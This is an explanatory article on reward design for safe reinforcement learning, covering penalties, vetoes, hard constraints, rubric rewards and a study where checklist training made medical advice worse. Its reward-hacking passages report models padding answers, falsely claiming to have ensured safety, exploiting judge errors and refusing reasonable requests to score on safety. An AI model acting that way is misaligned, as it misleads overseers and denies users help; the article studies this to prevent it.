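# Hard constraints and vetoes in reward design for safe reinforcement learning

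## Reward, total score and the three kinds of component

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system acts, a program grades the result with a number, and training changes the system so that the numbers rise. Engineers use it to teach robots to walk, and AI companies use it to shape how chat models answer.

Some of these systems must also obey safety rules. A designer can encode a rule as a penalty, which subtracts points from the score whenever the system breaks the rule, but the system can then make up the lost points elsewhere. Hard constraints and vetoes are alternatives. A hard constraint is a rule that the system may not break, however high it scores elsewhere. A veto cancels the score when a violation occurs, whereas a penalty only lowers it.

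### The basic terms

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models, explains the basic terms using a thermostat that should keep a room at 70°F. The *state* is the current temperature, and the *action* is to turn the heater on or off. The *reward* is a number that follows each action, here 1 if the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. The *policy* is the rule for choosing actions, such as "heater on below 70°F". In current systems it is usually a neural network. An untrained thermostat switches the heater at random, so the temperature swings wildly. Over many complete attempts, called *episodes*, the policy shifts towards the actions that earned more reward.

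Training aims at the rewards of the whole episode added together. Since chance plays a part (the same policy may meet a cold night or a mild one), the target is an average over everything that might happen, the *expected return*:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \, r(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

Here π is the policy, *r* is the reward for taking action *a* in state *s* at step *t*, and *T* is the number of steps in the episode. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. The symbol 𝔼 stands for the average.

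The formula adds up rewards over steps and averages over episodes. The reward at a single step is often also a sum, with one component for speed, for example, and another for comfort. The *total score* is the single number that results from all this summing and averaging, and training increases it. In any sum, a gain in one place can offset a loss in another. *Compensation* occurs when the system makes up for breaking a rule by scoring higher on other components, on other prompts or in other episodes.

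### How a language model gets its score

For a language model, the state is a prompt and the action is a complete answer. In the standard set-up, the episode ends after this one step, so discounting has no effect. No instrument measures whether an answer is good, so developers have to build something that produces the reward.

One solution is a *reward model*, a second neural network that learns from human comparisons. People see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. From many such choices the network learns to give each answer a score *r*, so that the gap between two scores predicts how often people prefer the first answer to the second:

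$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}}$$

An answer that scores one point higher than another has a 73% chance of being preferred, and one that scores three points higher has a 95% chance. Lambert points out that adding the same constant to every score changes none of these probabilities, so zero on this scale has no meaning of its own, which will matter for vetoes. Collecting the preferences creates another problem, because a person who picks the more useful of two answers despite one dangerous sentence has already traded safety for usefulness, and the reward model learns that trade.

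A *rubric* makes the trade visible. It is a checklist of written criteria against which a *judge model*, usually another language model, scores the answer. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, compute the reward as a weighted share of the criteria that the answer meets:

$$r(x, y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j \, c_j(x, y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

For prompt *x* and answer *y*, $c_j$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion *j* and 0 otherwise, and $w_j$ is the weight of that criterion. A language model wrote 7 to 20 criteria for each medical or scientific prompt and labelled each criterion by importance. "Essential" criteria have a weight of 1.0, "Important" ones 0.7 and "Optional" ones 0.3. "Pitfall" criteria have a weight of 0.8 and are worded positively, such as "avoids misinformation", so an answer that falls into the pitfall scores 0 on that criterion.

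With these weights, an answer can make up for failing one criterion by meeting others. Suppose a rubric has one criterion of each type. An answer that fails the pitfall criterion by including misinformation but meets all the others scores 2.0 out of 2.8, or 0.71. An answer that avoids the pitfall and gives the essential fact, but leaves out the important and optional points, scores lower, at 1.8 out of 2.8, or 0.64.

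Gunjal and colleagues also tried a version in which the judge model reads the whole rubric and returns one overall grade from 1 to 10. On their medical test this did better than the explicit sum (0.32 against 0.30 with one set of rubrics, 0.31 against 0.26 with another), but the exchange rates between criteria are then hidden inside the judge model. Rubrics have also spread beyond research papers. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) finds signs of rubric-like criteria in the technical reports on Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4, although the developers only partly document the practice.

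Once every answer has a score, training still has to decide which answers to make more likely. A common method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the company DeepSeek introduced. The model writes a group of answers to the same prompt (16 in the experiments of Gunjal and colleagues), and each answer competes only with the others in its group. Its *group-relative advantage* is its distance from the group's average score, divided by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread:

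$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Suppose four answers score 8, 7, 5 and 4. The average is 6, so training makes the first two more likely and the last two less likely. Scores of 108, 107, 105 and 104 would have exactly the same effect, because only the differences from the average matter.

### What may be exchanged for what

One test sorts the components of a reward into three kinds: what would the designer accept in exchange for a loss on this component?

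A *preference component* measures how good an acceptable behaviour is. A gain in one preference component can offset a loss in another, at the rate set by their weights. For example, a delivery robot's owner may well accept slightly less smooth driving if the robot delivers more parcels.

A *soft penalty* is a deduction for something undesirable that the designer will accept if the gain is large enough. Language-model training usually includes one. As Lambert describes, developers subtract from the reward a term that grows as the model's output drifts from that of the model they started with, because a model that drifts too far tends to exploit flaws in the reward model. Developers still allow drift, and a coefficient β sets how much it reduces the reward.

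Under the exchange test, a constraint is *hard* if no gain could compensate for violating it. *SARC* (2026), a framework for governing AI agents, requires simply that the violation not occur, and therefore keeps such rules out of the reward. Usage varies. *Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026), on spacecraft control, distinguishes hard from soft constraints by probability. Violating a hard constraint there can forfeit all later reward with certainty, while for a soft one the maximum probability of forfeiture is below one. The exchange test is stricter, since it allows no gain to compensate for a violation.

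The test concerns the designer's intent, which the formula may not match. If a designer considers a rule absolute but writes it into the reward as a deduction, the rule works as a soft penalty.

### A delivery robot, with and without a veto

A delivery robot can follow one of two plans. Plan A earns 10 points for parcels and 1 for smooth driving, but loses 3 for taking a short cut through a forbidden zone. Plan B takes a longer route, delivers fewer parcels and breaks no rules.

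| Plan | Parcels | Smooth driving | Forbidden zone | Sum | With veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | −3 | 8 | 0 |
| B | 6 | 1 | 0 | 7 | 7 |

Let *v* be 1 if the robot enters the zone and 0 if it does not. The sum is then

$$R_{\text{sum}} = r_{\text{parcels}} + r_{\text{smooth}} - 3v$$

and training on it favours plan A, by 8 to 7. Nor does the number 8 reveal that anything went wrong, because a lawful plan with 7 points for parcels and 1 for smooth driving would also total 8. Anyone who watches only the total score during training cannot tell the two apart.

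A larger deduction of 5 points would help in this instance, because plan A's total would fall to 6 and it would lose. But on a busier day, when the short cut brings 13 points for parcels, plan A's total would rise to 9 and it would win again. A larger deduction raises the reward needed to make a violation worthwhile, but doesn't rule the violation out.

The veto takes the forbidden zone out of the sum and turns *v* into a *veto flag*, a yes-or-no signal that cancels the score:

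$$R_{\text{veto}} = (1 - v)\,(r_{\text{parcels}} + r_{\text{smooth}})$$

Plan A now scores 0 × 11 = 0 and plan B scores 1 × 7 = 7. Extra parcels cannot raise plan A's score, since anything times zero is zero. If there are several rules, each gets its own factor. *CARE* (2026), a method for training language models on rubrics, multiplies the ordinary rubric score by a series of pass-or-fail checks, each worth 1 or 0, so a single failure makes the whole reward zero.

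All of this depends on the *detector*, the program, model or judge that decides whether a violation occurred. For the robot, it might be a position sensor, and for a chat model, it might be a second language model that reads the answer. If the detector misses the violation, *v* stays at 0 and plan A receives its full 11 points, which is more than it received under the sum.

The multiplication also has a quirk when scores can be negative. Imagine a plan that enters the forbidden zone and also drops its parcels, for a score of −2 before any veto. Multiplying by zero *raises* it to 0. Reward models invite this problem, because their zero point is arbitrary. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) avoids it with a one-sided formula, in which *z* is the preference reward:

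$$\bar{z} = z - v \, \max(z, 0)$$

If the flag is up, a positive reward drops to zero and a negative one stays the same. Plan A still gets 11 − 11 = 0, and the plan with the dropped parcels keeps its −2. If the flag is down, the reward doesn't change, so avoiding the violation earns no bonus. This is because, if staying out of the zone earned 3 points, a robot that never left the depot would collect them every day.

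The veto also changes what a model learns from a group of answers. If the best of the four earlier answers, which scored 8, 7, 5 and 4, contained a violation, the scores would become 0, 7, 5 and 4, and the average would fall from 6 to 4. Training would then most strongly discourage the answer it would otherwise have encouraged most, and the answer that scored 5 would move from below average to above it. If all four answers contained a violation, they would all score zero, so training on the comparison would not favor a mild violation over a gross one.

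The robot's short cut is a case of compensation in which every measurement is correct. The sensor detected the violation and the formula applied a penalty, but the penalty was too small. *Reward hacking* is a wider term for raising the measured score in ways that do not serve, or that damage, what the score was meant to measure. It includes cases in which the measurement itself goes wrong. Shan and Shao describe a version peculiar to rubrics, in which an answer satisfies the literal wording of a criterion but violates its meaning. A model may pad its answers because the rubric rewards completeness, or claim to have ensured safety when it has done nothing to ensure it. They also include refusing reasonable requests in order to score well on safety at the expense of helpfulness. Like the robot's short cut, this trades one component for another, but here the gain is in safety. A veto can stop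 such behaviour only where the designer has foreseen it and built a detector for it.

### Where a violation can count

A designer can make a violation count in four places. A term in the sum subtracts points for the violation, which the system can earn back elsewhere. A limit on average cost uses a separate measure of harm, the *cost*, which rises with each violation. Training then searches for the highest reward among policies whose expected cost stays under a stated limit, a problem called a *constrained Markov decision process*. A gate on the score cancels the reward for the plan or answer in which the detector found the violation. An *action block* stops the forbidden action before the system carries it out, if the check works.

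## Medical advice trained on a checklist: the score rises and the answers get worse

When medical advice is scored by a weighted sum, the violation that a model can offset with points from other criteria is often an omission, such as failing to tell a patient clearly to call an ambulance. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (September 2026) measured how training with a weighted checklist as the reward affects such advice.

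The researchers trained two Qwen3 language models, with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters. The medical prompts and rubrics came from the RubricHub dataset, whose medical rubrics typically have 20 to 30 criteria or slightly more. A judge model checked each criterion separately, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met, similar to the explicit sum used by Gunjal and colleagues. GRPO then compared eight answers to each prompt.

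The researchers tested the models on HealthBench, a benchmark of health conversations, and took two scores from it. *Coverage* is the score on HealthBench's detailed criteria for each conversation, the kind of checklist that training rewards models for satisfying. *Appropriateness* is the score on a separate set of 34 criteria that physicians had agreed on and that training never used. *RubricsTree* (2026), which uses the same criteria for a different purpose, gives emergency referral and responding appropriately under uncertainty as examples.

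On the 4B model, training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but cut appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. On the 8B model, coverage rose from 31.4 to 36.4 while appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5. Published work usually reports coverage, and by that measure both models improved. Much of the drop in appropriateness came early. When the researchers repeated the 4B runs and checked the model every 50 steps, appropriateness had already fallen from 55.8 to 35.9 by step 50 of 300.

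The trained 4B model's answers average 11,700 characters, about four times the untrained model's 3,000. In one answer, the instruction to call 911 first appears after 2,165 characters, or roughly 350 words. That answer still meets any criterion that requires only a mention of emergency care. Another user wrote just "My baby has a fever" and received a 10,890-character answer, which failed both of the physician criteria that applied to it. One of them requires that the referral to emergency care not be so wordy or indirect that it distracts the user from seeking help.

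### Why the sum invites this

Under the weighted sum, meeting a criterion adds its fixed share of the total weight to the reward, however hard the criterion is to meet. The study compares a correct decision about how urgently a patient needs care with a reminder to stay hydrated. At equal weights, both add the same reward, but the decision requires clinical reasoning that the model does not reliably have, while the reminder is very easy to produce.

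Some criteria in the training rubrics are easy to meet. One rubric is for a question from a user who has been in a car accident and asks what could be causing neck and abdominal pain. It has 32 criteria with a total weight of 233. Listing concrete urgent warning signs has a weight of 10, while stating that the pain follows a car accident, which the user has just said, has a weight of 8.

Criteria with equal weights can still have unequal influence. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) finds that a judge may score good and bad answers far apart on one criterion and close together on another, so the two criteria contribute unequal gains.

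Before any training, the researchers tested what the reward encouraged by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recording how the reward changed on a 100-point scale. Naming a concrete item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the key advice lowered it by 0.9, and recommending a needless high-risk test raised it by 0.3. A paraphrase that kept the meaning changed the reward by 1.1 points, so the effect of deleting the key advice is no larger than the judge's normal variation. If the effects are additive, an answer that drops the key advice and names one more item scores 6.4 points higher than the original.

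### Testing the other suspects

Longer answers are an obvious explanation for the fall, and there are several others. The researchers retrained the 4B model on the same prompts, varying the reward or the training settings. The rows for trained models below are averages over three runs.

| What training used | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
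| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum, critical criteria count triple | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum, strong penalty for drift | 49.3 | 28.4 |
| Same criteria in all-or-nothing groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall grade | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses (ProRubric) | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Halving the length limit made the answers 42% shorter but barely changed how appropriate they were. Tripling the weight of critical criteria also made little difference, even though this version removed the reward for formatting and duplicate criteria and penalised needless tests. Tripling the weight is like raising the delivery robot's deduction from 3 points to 5, and every criterion still earned its points separately.

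The KL penalty, which discourages the model from drifting away from the original, restored most of the lost appropriateness at its strongest setting (β = 0.04). But coverage was then only 1.8 points higher than the untrained model's, and the answers shrank back to 4,100 characters, so the model had largely stopped learning. At two weaker settings, appropriateness stayed between 25 and 28, and coverage fell below that of the ordinary sum.

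The training data don't seem to be the problem. Fine-tuning the model to imitate RubricHub's example answers, with no reward involved, raised appropriateness to 66.3.

The choice of judge affects the size of the loss but not its direction. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the judge behind the table, measured a loss of 28.1 points, while a judge from the same family as the training judge measured 8.2. On nearly half of the physician criteria, this second judge passed the trained model's answer and DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed it. Before training, the share was about a quarter. A third judge, GPT-5.6-luna, ranked the models in nearly the same order as DeepSeek-V4-Pro. In comparisons of paired answers without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model in 65.7% of the pairs with a clear winner, and GPT-5.6-luna preferred it in 93.6%.

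Appropriateness rose by 8.9 points when the same criteria, word for word, were put into groups that count only if every criterion in the group is met. This recovered about a third of what the weighted sum had lost. Asking the judge for one overall grade recovered 10.7 points, and this method also did better than the weighted sum in the medical test of Gunjal and colleagues.

### Groups that count only as a whole

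The study's own method, ProRubric, builds on this grouping. Before training begins, a language model sorts each checklist into two to five groups that follow the phases of a medical consultation, such as ruling out emergencies and deciding where the patient should go. A group earns its points only if all its criteria hold, which makes it *conjunctive*:

$$R_{\text{group}} = \frac{1}{W} \sum_k W_k \prod_{i \in G_k} q_i$$

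Here $G_k$ is the set of criteria in group *k*, $W_k$ is the sum of their absolute weights, and $W$ is the total weight of all groups. The factor $q_i$ is 1 if the answer complies with criterion *i* and 0 otherwise. For a criterion that describes something to avoid, complying means avoiding it. One failure makes the group's product zero, so the answer loses the group's whole weight $W_k$.

This changes what the model gains by improving on a single criterion. Let $p_j$ be the probability that the model's answer complies with criterion *j*. If the criteria succeed or fail independently, the expected reward rises with $p_i$ at the rate

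$$\frac{W_k}{W} \prod_{j \neq i} p_j$$

where the product covers only the other criteria in the same group.

Suppose a group has two easy criteria, which the model meets 90% of the time, and a hard one that it meets 20% of the time. A small improvement on an easy criterion is multiplied by the other two probabilities, 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, while the same improvement on the hard one is multiplied by 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The improvement on the hard criterion is therefore worth 4.5 times as much, whereas in a sum with equal weights the two would be worth the same. The drawback is that when a group has several hard criteria, progress on any one of them brings little reward.

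Grouping cannot penalise a fault that no criterion mentions, such as burying the decision under unrequested material. ProRubric therefore rewrites each group as a short description that ends with a *failure clause*, a condition under which the group earns nothing whatever else the answer contains. The car-accident rubric becomes four groups:

- emergency recognition, with a weight of 59
- possible causes, with a weight of 118
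- expected examinations and tests, with a weight of 36
- clear communication, with a weight of 20

The emergency group fails if, for example, the answer presents the situation as non-urgent. In practice, the judge reads the group's description, including its failure clause, and returns a single yes or no for the group, rather than separate verdicts for a program to multiply.

A failure clause cancels only the points in its own group, unlike a veto that cancels the whole score, so an answer still earns points from the other groups. With the weights above, an answer that fails only the emergency group scores 174 out of 233, or 0.75. An answer that sends the patient to urgent care but fails the group on possible causes scores 115, or 0.49, even though its omission is less dangerous.

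### A partial recovery

On the 4B model, ProRubric reached a coverage of 35.0 and an appropriateness of 36.8. On the 8B model, its appropriateness was 45.8, against 29.5 for the weighted sum. Both appropriateness scores are clearly better than the weighted sum's but well below those of the untrained models. The researchers see a trade-off between appropriateness and coverage, since the untrained model's conservative answers miss most of the detailed criteria. The judges that saw no rubric disagreed about which answers were better. GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained 4B model to ProRubric in 80.2% of the decided pairs, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro did so in only 33.1%.

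Adding the groups together explains part of the remaining gap, because an answer still earns reward for material that completes another group. ProRubric's answers average 9,800 characters, more than three times the length of the untrained model's. The fever question got a better answer, which met both physician criteria, but at 5,277 characters it is still a long reply to a worried parent.

Removing most of the failure clauses lowered appropriateness only from 36.8 to 34.5, a drop close to the variation between training runs. Their effect was clearer in the editing test, where adding a needless medical test to an answer now lowered the score by 5.8 points. Deleting the key advice lowered it by only 2.2 points even under ProRubric, possibly because many of the untrained model's answers already failed the relevant group and could not lose more points there.

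The results also support all-or-nothing scoring less strongly than the formula might suggest. A version of ProRubric that gave partial credit for each group did about as well (36.3), and so did the single overall grade. Merging everything into one all-or-nothing group gave the same appropriateness but lower coverage, and about two thirds of the sets of answers then received identical rewards, leaving GRPO no differences to learn from. In all the better versions, no criterion earns points on its own, and the study accordingly does not claim that a strict conjunction is best.

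For medical advice alone, imitation worked better than any of these rewards. The model fine-tuned on example answers scored far higher than ProRubric on appropriateness and about the same on coverage. But at 8B, its accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, fell by 12.0 points, while ProRubric's rose by 7.1.

A weighted sum does not always make answers worse. The researchers also trained models in three other domains and scored them on four general criteria, such as whether an answer addresses the main request first. With the weighted sum, this score fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing. The researchers do not explain why writing improved.

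### Missing criteria as a rival explanation

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) had reported the same reversal in May and attributed it to what rubrics leave out. The researchers trained an older model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on RubricHub prompts, also with a weighted sum. To separate the judge's mistakes from flaws in the rubric, they compared a weak training judge with a strong one and used three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) as referees.

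With the weak judge, the model increasingly exploited the judge's errors. Among the medical criteria that the judge newly credited, the share that all three referees rejected grew from 39% to 65% during training. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%. But even with the strong judge, the referees' preference reversed when they judged without the rubric. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the medical prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they did not.

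On a seven-point scale, the referees' ratings rose by 1.07 points for completeness but fell by 2.91 for conciseness, 1.10 for relevance and 0.85 for factual correctness. The safety rating fell by only 0.15, so the referees objected mostly to padding and errors rather than dangerous advice.

Mahmoud and colleagues trace this to an imbalance in the rubrics. Presence criteria, which cover what an answer should contain, carry 90.2% of the weight, while absence criteria, which cover what it should leave out, such as false statements, carry 8.6%. Listing the facts an answer should contain is much easier than listing every way it could mislead. During training, the model met more of the presence criteria (42.5%, up from 27.6%) and slightly fewer of the absence criteria (49.6%, down from 51.6%). As the researchers acknowledge, this is a correlation, and they ran each configuration only once. Every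 run used a weighted sum, so the experiment also cannot show whether the same incomplete rubric would have done less harm if the criteria had been combined differently.

The September study kept the wording of the criteria fixed and found that, in medicine, regrouping them or grading them together recovers between 32% and 38% of the loss. Missing criteria plausibly account for some of the rest. The researchers tested this by adding one general criterion to every checklist, which asked that the response answer the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking. Under the weighted sum, this raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.2, almost as much as regrouping did. Adding it to ProRubric raised appropriateness from 36.8 to 43.1. The two explanations therefore look complementary, although the gains are less surprising because the added criterion covers nearly the same things as the physician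 criteria.

*Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) changes both what the reward measures and how it combines the measurements. It treats coverage as *recall*, the share of the desired content that the answer includes, and adds *precision*, the share of the answer's sentences that are both necessary and correct. The reward is a weighted harmonic mean of the two. With equal weights, a recall of 0.9 and a precision of 0.1 give 0.18, where an ordinary average would give 0.5, so high coverage cannot make up for very low precision. On RubricHub's medical prompts, the model trained with this reward beat the untrained model in 68.0% of comparisons, against 10.6% for the model trained with the coverage reward alone. This comparison does not show how much of the gain comes from adding precision and how much from using the harmonic mean.

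Some evidence also suggests that aggregation matters little. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) kept the criteria and the judge's verdicts fixed, varied the weights and hierarchy used to combine them, and found no consistent improvement. However, the experiment only evaluated answers and did not train a model on the scores. Two formulas may rank ordinary answers about equally well and still differ once a model is trained to maximize them and finds answers that exploit them. The experiment also did not test all-or-nothing groups.

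Conjunctive groups are vulnerable to a grading error found in the May study. When a training judge wrongly gave credit, the most common error, at 32.9% of cases, was accepting an answer that met only one part of a criterion with several required parts. The judge must also check several requirements at once in an all-or-nothing group, so a judge that makes this error will pass groups that should fail.

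Model judges, not clinicians, scored the trained models in both studies. The September study also compared its judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with physicians on a separate set of HealthBench answers. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the judge's agreement score was 0.62 and the average physician's was 0.65. The judge matched the physicians on emergency referrals, but on complex responses its score was 0.45 against their 0.57. Because the same judge scored every method, the comparisons between methods are more reliable than the absolute scores. Neither study measured whether a patient would stop reading before reaching the advice to call 911.

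## One risky choice: what a penalty, a veto and a constraint each prevent

In the medical study, any reader could see when a model had left out the key advice. Many safety violations, however, happen by chance. A car that overtakes on a blind bend usually doesn't crash. Because training raises the average reward over all outcomes, a policy may still risk a violation even if every violation is punished.

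### A gamble against a penalty

An example in *SARC* reduces the problem to a single decision. A safe act always pays 0. A risky act pays G with probability 1 − ε. With probability ε it causes a violation, which ends the episode and costs a penalty M. The violation also forfeits the gain, so the outcome is −M rather than G − M. On average, the risky act earns

$$(1-\varepsilon)G - \varepsilon M$$

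It beats the safe act when this average is above 0. Moving the terms with ε to the other side gives G > ε(G + M), so the risky act wins whenever

$$\varepsilon < \frac{G}{G+M}$$

Suppose G is 10 and the risky act causes a violation once in 1,000 attempts. Its average reward is then 9.99 − 0.001M, so the safe act is better only if M exceeds 9,990. A penalty of 100 is ten times the gain, but it deters the risky act only if the chance of a violation is above 10/110, or about 9%.

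For any finite M, the fraction G/(G + M) is above zero, so the policy will take a risk if it is small enough. Setting M at 10,000 stops the gamble above. But an act with the same gain that fails once in 2,000 attempts earns 4.995 points on average, so the policy still chooses it. A policy that takes this risk 2,000 times has a 63% chance of causing at least one violation.

The example proves that no fixed M works for every ε. It doesn't prove that penalties always fail, because some M is large enough for any known gain and ε. *SARC* also doesn't claim that reward functions can never represent a constraint. A designer who knows the largest possible gain and the smallest risk that any forbidden gamble carries can calculate a sufficient penalty. Designers rarely know either number, and very large penalties make training numerically unstable.

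Published reward functions for self-driving cars show that a plausible penalty can be far too weak to deter a crash. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) compared a parked car with one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Seven of nine published reward functions scored the crash higher than staying parked, so they would favor making the trip even if the crash were certain.

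For each of the nine, the researchers then calculated how many kilometres per collision would make driving and staying parked equally good, as in the calculation for ε. Even under the strictest, driving would score at least as well as staying parked for a car that crashed about 2,000 times as often as a drunk American aged 16 or 17, by the researchers' rough estimate of that driver's crash rate. One of the nine was for a racing video game, so real-world standards do not apply to it.

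A designer might keep the collision penalty low on purpose, because a car crashes often early in training and can learn from a heavy penalty never to move. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* suggests starting with a policy that already drives fairly well, or raising the penalty gradually to its true value as the driving improves.

### What a veto changes

As with the delivery robot, a veto that sets the score to zero removes the gain G from an act that is certain to cause a violation, however large G is. The safe act therefore always scores higher if its score, S, is above 0.

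Against a gamble, the veto is much weaker. The risky act now earns G when it succeeds and 0 when it fails, so its average is (1 − ε)G. The safe act wins only if

$$\varepsilon > 1 - \frac{S}{G}$$

With S = 8 and G = 10, the veto deters the risky act only if its probability of causing a violation is above 0.2. An act that causes a violation in 19% of attempts still scores 8.1 on average, which beats the safe 8. In *SARC*'s original example, where the safe act scores 0, a veto deters no gamble, because any chance of scoring G is better than a certain 0. The veto cancels the score only in episodes with a violation, so the full scores from other episodes can still compensate for them.

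The same arithmetic applies to guessing in tests of factual knowledge. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), a study of systems that look up documents before answering, gives 1 point for a correct answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. Answering is then worthwhile only if the system is at least 80% confident. If a wrong answer scored 0, guessing would always be worthwhile. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) likewise pairs a penalty of 1 with a confidence threshold of 50%, and a penalty of 9 with a threshold of 90%. It proposes stating the threshold in the test instructions so that a model can guess only when it is worthwhile.

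A designer can strengthen the veto with a *negative floor*, which replaces the score after a violation with a negative number, −F. This works exactly like the penalty in *SARC*'s example, where the violation also forfeited the gain. When the safe act pays S, the risky act wins if

$$\varepsilon < \frac{G-S}{G+F}$$

The table compares the rules when the safe act pays 8. The last two columns give the risk below which the gamble wins.

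| Rule | Score after a violation | Gain of 10 | Gain of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduct 10 points | G − 10 | 20% | any risk, even a certain violation |
| Veto to zero | 0 | 20% | 92% |
| Floor at −10 | −10 | 10% | 84% |
| Floor at −1,990 | −1,990 | 0.1% | 4.4% |
| Permit no chance of a violation | act excluded | none | none |

For a gain of 10, deducting 10 points and vetoing the score have the same effect, but for a gain of 100 only the veto still deters a violation that is sure to occur. The veto and the floors allow more risk as the gain grows. Capping the score, for example at 1 in a rubric, limits the gain from any gamble, so a floor chosen for that maximum stays strong enough.

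These thresholds assume that training compares plain averages. In GRPO, dividing by the group's standard deviation limits the effect of any penalty. Suppose that in a group of 16 answers, eight are safe and score 8, and eight take a 0.1% risk and score 10. If no violation occurs, each risky answer gets an advantage of +1 and each safe one −1. If one answer causes a violation, its advantage can't fall below about −3.9, because a larger penalty also raises the standard deviation. A risky answer's average advantage therefore stays near +0.99, and training keeps encouraging the risk whether the floor is −1,990 or −1,000,000. Subtracting the group's average without dividing by the standard deviation would preserve the size of the penalty.

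### Permitting no chance of a violation

A constraint can rule out the gamble directly. In *SARC*, a separate cost is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, and the expected cost may not exceed 0. A policy that chooses the risky act with any positive probability has a positive expected cost, so the constraint excludes it whatever G is.

This is the only rule in the table that never depends on the gain, but the designer must know which acts carry a risk. If an act causes a violation once in 1,000 attempts on average, 1,000 attempts will show no violation 37% of the time. After about 3,000 attempts without a violation, a designer can say with 95% confidence only that the risk is below 0.1%, and no number of trials can establish that it is zero. *SARC* enforces hard constraints with action blocks, but the designer still has to know which acts to block.

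The zero limit also fails if every available act carries some risk. A car on a public road can always be hit, even when parked. No policy then satisfies the constraint, and the constraint provides no way to choose the least bad one. Designers can instead allow a small expected cost, as the constrained methods for simulated robots do.

### When a finite penalty is enough

Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. They proved that a large enough finite penalty makes the best policy both safe and as good as any safe policy can be. A larger penalty does no harm in theory. Their proof relies on these assumptions:

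- The system is *deterministic*, so the same action in the same state always has the same result.
- Rewards stay within fixed bounds, and later rewards count for less.
- Failure means reaching a fixed set of states, where the episode ends. (The result also extends to systems that continue after failing, with a larger penalty.)
- The system starts in a state from which it can avoid failure forever.
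- Once failure has become unavoidable, it arrives within a fixed maximum time.
- Training finds a policy that is exactly optimal for the penalised reward.

*SARC*'s example breaks only the first assumption, determinism, because its risky act fails only some of the time. The other assumptions hold, since the safe act can avoid failure forever, rewards are bounded and a violation comes at once. In a deterministic version, the risky act would cause a violation either always or never. If always, its payoff would be −M, and any positive penalty would make the safe act better.

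The size of the penalty still depends on the system. Massiani and colleagues illustrate this with a robot on a shelf. The robot loses points steadily until it reaches the far end, where it can rest at no cost. If it drives off the near edge, a badly designed reward gives it points while it falls, and then it breaks. The penalty comes only at the end of the fall, so discounting shrinks it. The necessary penalty grows roughly in proportion to

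$$\exp(T_f / \tau)$$

where $T_f$ is the duration of the fall and τ is the time scale over which the robot discounts future rewards. With their settings for the shelf and a τ of 1, a fall of one time unit requires a penalty of about 4.4. A fall of five units requires about 295. No single penalty is therefore enough for every deterministic system either.

The two results are consistent, because a designer can often find a sufficient penalty for one known system, but no single penalty is sufficient for all systems. In the deterministic proof, the limits on rewards and on the time to failure make a sufficient penalty possible. In *SARC*'s gamble, the designer would also need a lower limit on ε. Massiani and colleagues expect their result to extend to systems with random disturbances, as long as some policy stays safe whatever the disturbance. *SARC*'s example meets that condition because the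 safe act never fails, but the required penalty grows without limit as ε shrinks. If no policy is free of risk, Massiani and colleagues expect a failure penalty to make the resulting policy worse, and they recommend a limit on risk instead.

Changing the task reward can reduce the penalty a system needs. In a simplified satellite model, Massiani and colleagues first rewarded only reaching and holding the target position, and any positive penalty was enough. When they instead gave 1 point for every step near the target, the penalty had to rise to 111, because the satellite could collect points even when it was moving too fast to avoid failure. Another reward, which deducted points for high speed and for using the thruster, required a penalty of 136 because it made some safe states less attractive than states from which failure was unavoidable.

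The proof also applies only when the permitted risk is zero. In another of their examples, the best policy under a small risk limit takes the forbidden act 10% of the time. With a penalty instead of a limit, the best policy always takes the act if the penalty is below 10 and never takes it if the penalty is above 10. At exactly 10, every frequency scores the same, so the reward does not steer training toward 10%. The proof does not cover policies that neural networks represent only approximately, which includes most current systems.

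*Safety-Aware Task Composition for Discrete and Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (Leahy, Mann and Serlin, 2023) gives a method for choosing penalties in deterministic navigation. It ranks bad behaviours and penalises each worse kind $C_p$ times as heavily as the one before. $C_p$ must be at least the number of steps in the longest detour the robot might need.

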